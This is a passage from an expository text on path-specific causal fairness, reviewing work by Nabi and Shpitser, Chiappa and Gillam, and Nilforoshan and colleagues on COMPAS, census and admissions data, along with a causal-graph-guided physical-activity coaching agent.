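In work on fairness, the cause is a protected attribute such as race or sex, and the outcome is a decision or prediction about the person. Whether such an attribute can be a cause in a graph is disputed, as discussed earlier. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along pathways that people consider unacceptable. They cite a 1996 case in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. In mediation terms, that question is about a natural direct effect.

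One method fits a predictive model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the estimated unfair effect within set limits. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise constrains the average effect along any chosen set of unfair pathways when fitting a predictor.

Nabi and Shpitser first tried this on records from Broward County, Florida, where officials had used a program called COMPAS to assess defendants before trial. They predicted whether defendants would reoffend, allowing race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Requiring this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas leaving race out reduced it to 64.0 per cent.

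This constraint applies only to the average, so a model could satisfy it by treating young black defendants more harshly than young white ones and older black defendants more leniently than older white ones.

Nabi and Shpitser also estimated that the corresponding ratio for COMPAS itself was 2.1 and called the program severely discriminatory. The evidence for this is weak. They did not have the program or all its inputs, so they approximated its scores from convictions, age and gender. A score computed only from those inputs cannot change when race changes and the inputs stay fixed, so race has no direct effect on it. The estimate of 2.1 comes from a looser model in which race can still affect the score.

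In a second test, they used census data on 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They forbade the direct route from sex to income and every route that starts with an effect of sex on marital status. They allowed routes that start with an effect of sex on education or occupation. The constraint reduced the effect along the forbidden routes from an odds ratio of 3.16 to nearly 1, but accuracy fell from 82 to 72 per cent. Much of the loss arose because the model ignored new people's marital status, education and work, which all partly reflected the unfair influence, and averaged over the possible values instead.

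### Correcting a person's record

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keep more of this information by correcting each record. For a woman in the census data, with male as the baseline, the method works like this:

1. Infer the hidden personal factors that, together with her sex and background, account for her marital status, education and work.
2. Recompute her marital status as if she were a man with the same factors.
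3. Recompute her education and work using the corrected marital status, but leave her sex as it is on the permitted routes.
4. Predict her income from these values, with her sex set to male on the direct route.

Estimating the average unfair effect requires only one value of marital status per person, because all causal pathways through it are forbidden. Correcting an individual woman's record requires inferring, from her actual marital status, what it would have been if she were a man. Equations that fit the data equally well can give different answers, as the simulators of topic choice did.

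The inferred factors can also carry information about sex back into the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam therefore added a penalty for differences between the factors inferred for men and for women. The penalty reduced the difference in the marital status factor about 200-fold by their measure, but this does not show that the pairing is right.

| Data | Forbidden routes | Accuracy with all routes | Accuracy with forbidden routes removed |
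|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser | Direct | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Census, Nabi and Shpitser | Direct; through marital status | 82% | 72% |
| Census, Chiappa and Gillam | Direct; through marital status | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Berkeley admissions with added bias, Chiappa and Gillam | Direct | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| German credit, Chiappa and Gillam | Direct; through savings, account status and housing | 76.0% | 76.0% |

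The census result depends on when training stops. Chiappa and Gillam got 79.4 per cent accuracy after 15,000 steps but 74.0 per cent after 20,000, and they describe the lower figure as the accuracy of a dummy classifier. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's 72 per cent suggests that their constrained model had learned very little about who earns more.

Accuracy is a poor measure of success because the outcomes in the data include the unfair influence. The Berkeley test is more informative because Chiappa and Gillam altered the admissions data to favour men directly, so they knew which influence to remove. Predictions from department choice alone were 67.9 per cent accurate, and the corrected predictions came within a percentage point of that. Only a model that reproduced the discrimination could reach 71.6 per cent.

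### When the unfair effect cannot be computed

A hidden common cause can make the unfair effect impossible to identify. Of the three remedies Nabi and Shpitser suggest, the most direct is to measure the hidden cause or find good proxies for it. Another is to use bounds on the unfair effect and require the constraint to hold for every value between them. Researchers had already derived such bounds for direct effects when the mediator takes a limited number of values.

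The remaining option is to constrain a larger set of routes whose combined effect is identifiable. This limits the unfair effect only if all the routes affect the decision in the same direction. Suppose a hiring model lowers women's chances by 10 percentage points through the direct route and raises them by 10 points through a skills test. The combined effect is zero, so the model satisfies the constraint even though it still discriminates directly against women.

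Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling it "redefining success". They are right, because leaving engagement out of the graph in the two-model example also produced a formula, but that formula gave the wrong answer in one of the models.

### Do fair policies serve anyone?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that even a perfectly measured constraint usually leads to bad decisions. They imagine a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both directly, for example through access to coaching, and by improving applicants' preparation. The college permits the route through preparation and forbids the other:

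```
permitted:  race ──► opportunities ──► preparation ──► test score ──► admission
forbidden:  race ──► opportunities ──► test score ──► admission
```

The college wants applicants with the same race and score to have the same average chance of admission as they would if their race had been different along the forbidden route. This turns admissions into a lottery:

1. Among applicants of one race, take the score with the highest chance of admission, say 90 per cent.
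2. If race had been different along the forbidden route, these applicants would have had a variety of scores, including every possible one.
3. The average chance of admission over those scores must also be 90 per cent.
4. No score has a higher chance than 90 per cent, so every score must have exactly that chance.

Test scores therefore can't affect admission at all, although the college considered part of their influence legitimate. The published proof also switches the race that the college sees, so applicants of all races must have the same chance of admission. In the paper's worked example, however, the direct arrow from race to admission keeps the applicant's actual race, so the chances could differ between races but not between scores.

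The college could do better than either lottery by admitting the same number of people from each race as the lottery does, but choosing those with the best scores. More of its students would graduate, and the class would be just as diverse. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a more general result. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is a feasible alternative everybody would consider better. The result assumes that people agree on which applicants are worth admitting and rank applicants of the same race in the same order, but they may differ in how much they value diversity.

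The lottery result has exceptions. If the forbidden route shifted everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could use two thresholds that differ by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect this to be rare. The result also doesn't apply to constraints that hold only on average across broader groups, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, although policies that satisfy those constraints are typically still dominated.

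A defender of path-specific fairness can object that the theorem's "everybody" excludes people who care about how the college decides as well as who graduates. Such a person might think that judging an applicant by a biased score wrongs the applicant. This is a good reply to the charge that everyone would reject the policy, but it doesn't justify the lottery, which also discards the influence of preparation that the college wanted to keep.

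The college would also have trouble applying its rule because educational opportunities are a recanting witness. Nilforoshan and colleagues could compute the effect for their 100,000 simulated applicants only because they had written the simulation's equations.

### The same problem for a recommender

An agent with a path-specific objective can also make a dominated choice. Suppose the recommender has a fourth feed, which leaves 50 of every 100 users hard-line. Moderate users click on it 10 times and hard-line users 55 times.

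| | Path-specific score | Actual clicks per user | Hard-line users per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored feed | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Fourth feed | 19 | 32.5 | 50 |

The agent picks the tailored feed, although anyone who wants more clicks and fewer hard-line users would prefer the fourth.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend stating the desired outcomes directly, for instance by giving diversity a value in the college's objective. This is reasonable when people can measure the outcomes and agree on which are better. It is much less helpful for political opinions, which designers may not want to rank. A designer willing to say only that fewer conversions are better could add an impact measure.

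### An activity coach with a benefit route and a burden route

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that decides when to send people suggestions to be physically active. They designed it for a trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, scheduled to start in autumn 2026. About half the patients would use the agent for 36 weeks. The agent makes two decisions a day from Monday to Saturday. Its goal is to improve how patients feel about physical activity, as measured by a weekly questionnaire.

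Experts drew a causal graph with two routes from a suggestion to those feelings:

```
benefit:  suggestion ──► expected enjoyment, steps ──► feelings next week
burden:   suggestion ──► app use, tracker wear, survey completion
                     ──► perceived usefulness next week
                     ──► expected enjoyment, steps ──► feelings the week after
```

The agent's objective permits both routes, since the harm from annoying people should count against a suggestion. The objective therefore needs no nested counterfactuals. The designers use the graph to decide which information the agent should keep, to estimate missing values, and to divide credit for one weekly result among twelve decisions. A mistake in the graph could make the agent learn badly, but it would not change the agent's objective.

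The app and a wristband tracker record steps, app use and tracker wear, while patients answer surveys about their feelings, expected enjoyment and how useful the app seems. Perceived usefulness can't be observed directly, so the agent infers it from survey answers and behaviour. The designers assume that people skip surveys because the system has become a burden, and that a skipped survey gives no further information about how they feel about activity. This could easily be wrong for patients who stop answering because they have come to dislike exercise.

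Liu and colleagues tested versions of the agent in a simulator based on 28 people from an earlier trial. Between 89.9 and 97.7 per cent of the real measurements fell within the simulator's 95 per cent intervals, depending on the type of measurement. Several versions of the agent did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only one that did better combined a bonus for increases in perceived usefulness with a learned division of each week's reward among the decisions. Its advantage was small except where the researchers had strengthened the benefit route.

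These tests don't show that the two routes exist, because the designers built both into the simulator. A simulator with a different graph might fit the same 28 people equally well.

The trial could test part of the graph. Whenever suggestions are available, the agent sends one with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, so researchers can estimate how suggestions change steps, app use and feelings. They can't check the rest of the burden route in the same way, because nobody assigns perceived usefulness at random. To separate the effects of the two routes, they would also need to rule out hidden common causes, such as an illness that reduces both walking and app use.

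A recommender company could run a similar trial by assigning feeds at random and surveying users' opinions every week. This would measure how much each feed changes opinions on average, which is direct evidence about whether opinions are stable under that feed.
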